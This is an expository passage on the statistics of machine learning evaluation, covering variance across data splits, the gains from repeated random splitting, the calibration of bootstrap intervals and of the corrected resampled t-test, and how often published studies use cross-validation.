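Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variance on a task was about as large as the improvements successive papers reported. They recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible between runs, including the data split and the whole tuning procedure, because this makes the estimate of average performance more precise. A researcher who trains five networks on one fixed split and reports the standard deviation of their scores leaves out the largest source of variance, the choice of data.

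### How much repeated splitting helps

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* expresses the benefit of random splits as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise result. Its experiments measured each model's true error on 100,000 simulated observations, about 245,000 images of tissue samples, or 600,000 restaurant and business reviews, so noise in that measurement was negligible.

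Every split used 20% of the data for testing. Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that all the models make the same errors. Under that assumption, S splits would give a gain of S/[1 + 0.2(S − 1)], which cannot exceed 5 because the whole dataset is five times as large as one test set. The table compares this theoretical gain with the gains on simulated regression data with 1,000 training observations.

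| Learner | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, all models make the same errors | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Ensemble of randomised trees | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The assumption is accurate for the two stable learners. The other two gain more because their models make different errors on the same case. On the real data, 20 splits gave gains of about 8 to 11 for image classifiers and 6 to 11 for language models. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 repetitions.

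The gain can be above 5, even though this exceeds the amount of data available, because the target is an average over many models. If 20 networks each misclassify a different fifth of the patients, every patient has an average loss close to 0.2, and a few patients are enough to measure the networks' average accuracy. The accuracy of one particular network is still as hard to measure as before. The gain also leaves out differences in the models' true errors, so it describes precision for the fold-average test error, not for expected risk or the risk of the final model.

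Retraining on a fixed split helps much less than drawing new splits. With 100 training observations, 20 new splits gave the small neural network a gain of 6.7, while 20 retrainings on one split gave 2.1. For ridge regression, which has no random element, the gains were 3.9 and 1.0.

After running three splits, an analyst can roughly predict the gain from running more. The prediction uses the correlation between the models' losses on cases that two splits both tested. Multiplying this correlation by the test share gives the redundancy, which replaces 0.2 in the formula. A correlation of 0.5 gives a redundancy of 0.1 and a predicted gain of 6.9 from 20 splits. Across 36 combinations of network, training size and performance measure on the tissue images, the rank correlation between redundancy and gain was −0.90. However, the redundancy cannot be used to calculate a standard error, because it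 omits the covariance that arises when one split trains on another's test cases, and an analyst cannot determine that covariance from the dataset at hand.

The study also checked its own bootstrap intervals, which were for the sample gain, not for accuracy. The bootstrap resampled whole repetitions of the experiment, each with its own data, so dependence between folds was not a problem. Even so, nominal 95% intervals contained the estimate from all 1,000 repetitions only 90% of the time when computed from 50 repetitions, and 93% of the time when computed from 200. A few repetitions had extreme errors, and a group of 50 often included none of them. Bias-corrected and other bootstrap intervals did no better, with coverage of 86% to 90%.

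A final experiment applied the corrected resampled t-test to pairs of image classifiers. The two networks truly differed in 14 comparisons. With 20 splits, the test never detected the difference in nine of these, and its highest detection rate in any of them was about 30%. When the two algorithms were identical, the test gave false alarms in less than 3% of runs on average. This is weak evidence of calibration, because both sets of scores came from one algorithm on different splits of the same dataset. Sampling variance therefore largely cancelled, and the test would have passed even if its correction for that variance were too small. The very low detection rates suggest that the correction was too large for these networks, which is consistent with their low redundancy of 0.03 to 0.10 for accuracy.

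On the reviews, one language model usually beat another but occasionally failed to learn, which pulled its average accuracy slightly below the other's. Comparing them on a single split correctly identified the model with the higher average accuracy in 24% of runs, and using 20 splits did so in 56%. An interval that assumes normally distributed scores describes such a model poorly, particularly if training doesn't fail in any of the splits the analyst runs.

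### What published studies report

More of the available counts cover validation methods than intervals. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* cites Kolasa and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare. Of the 10,963 studies in those reviews, fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation. Dependence between folds doesn't arise in studies that use a single held-out set.

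Varoquaux searched Google Scholar for brain imaging studies and found that about 15% of the results for one common type of study, and about 31% for another, also mentioned permutations, though a search term is only a rough sign of what a study did. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times to see how high an accuracy could arise by chance. It can show that a model does better than guessing, but it does not give an interval for the model's accuracy.

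Neither count shows how many studies report an interval or which formula they use. Roth calls the fold recipe the default but cites no survey, so the 55% figure measures how that recipe performs, not how often published intervals are wrong.
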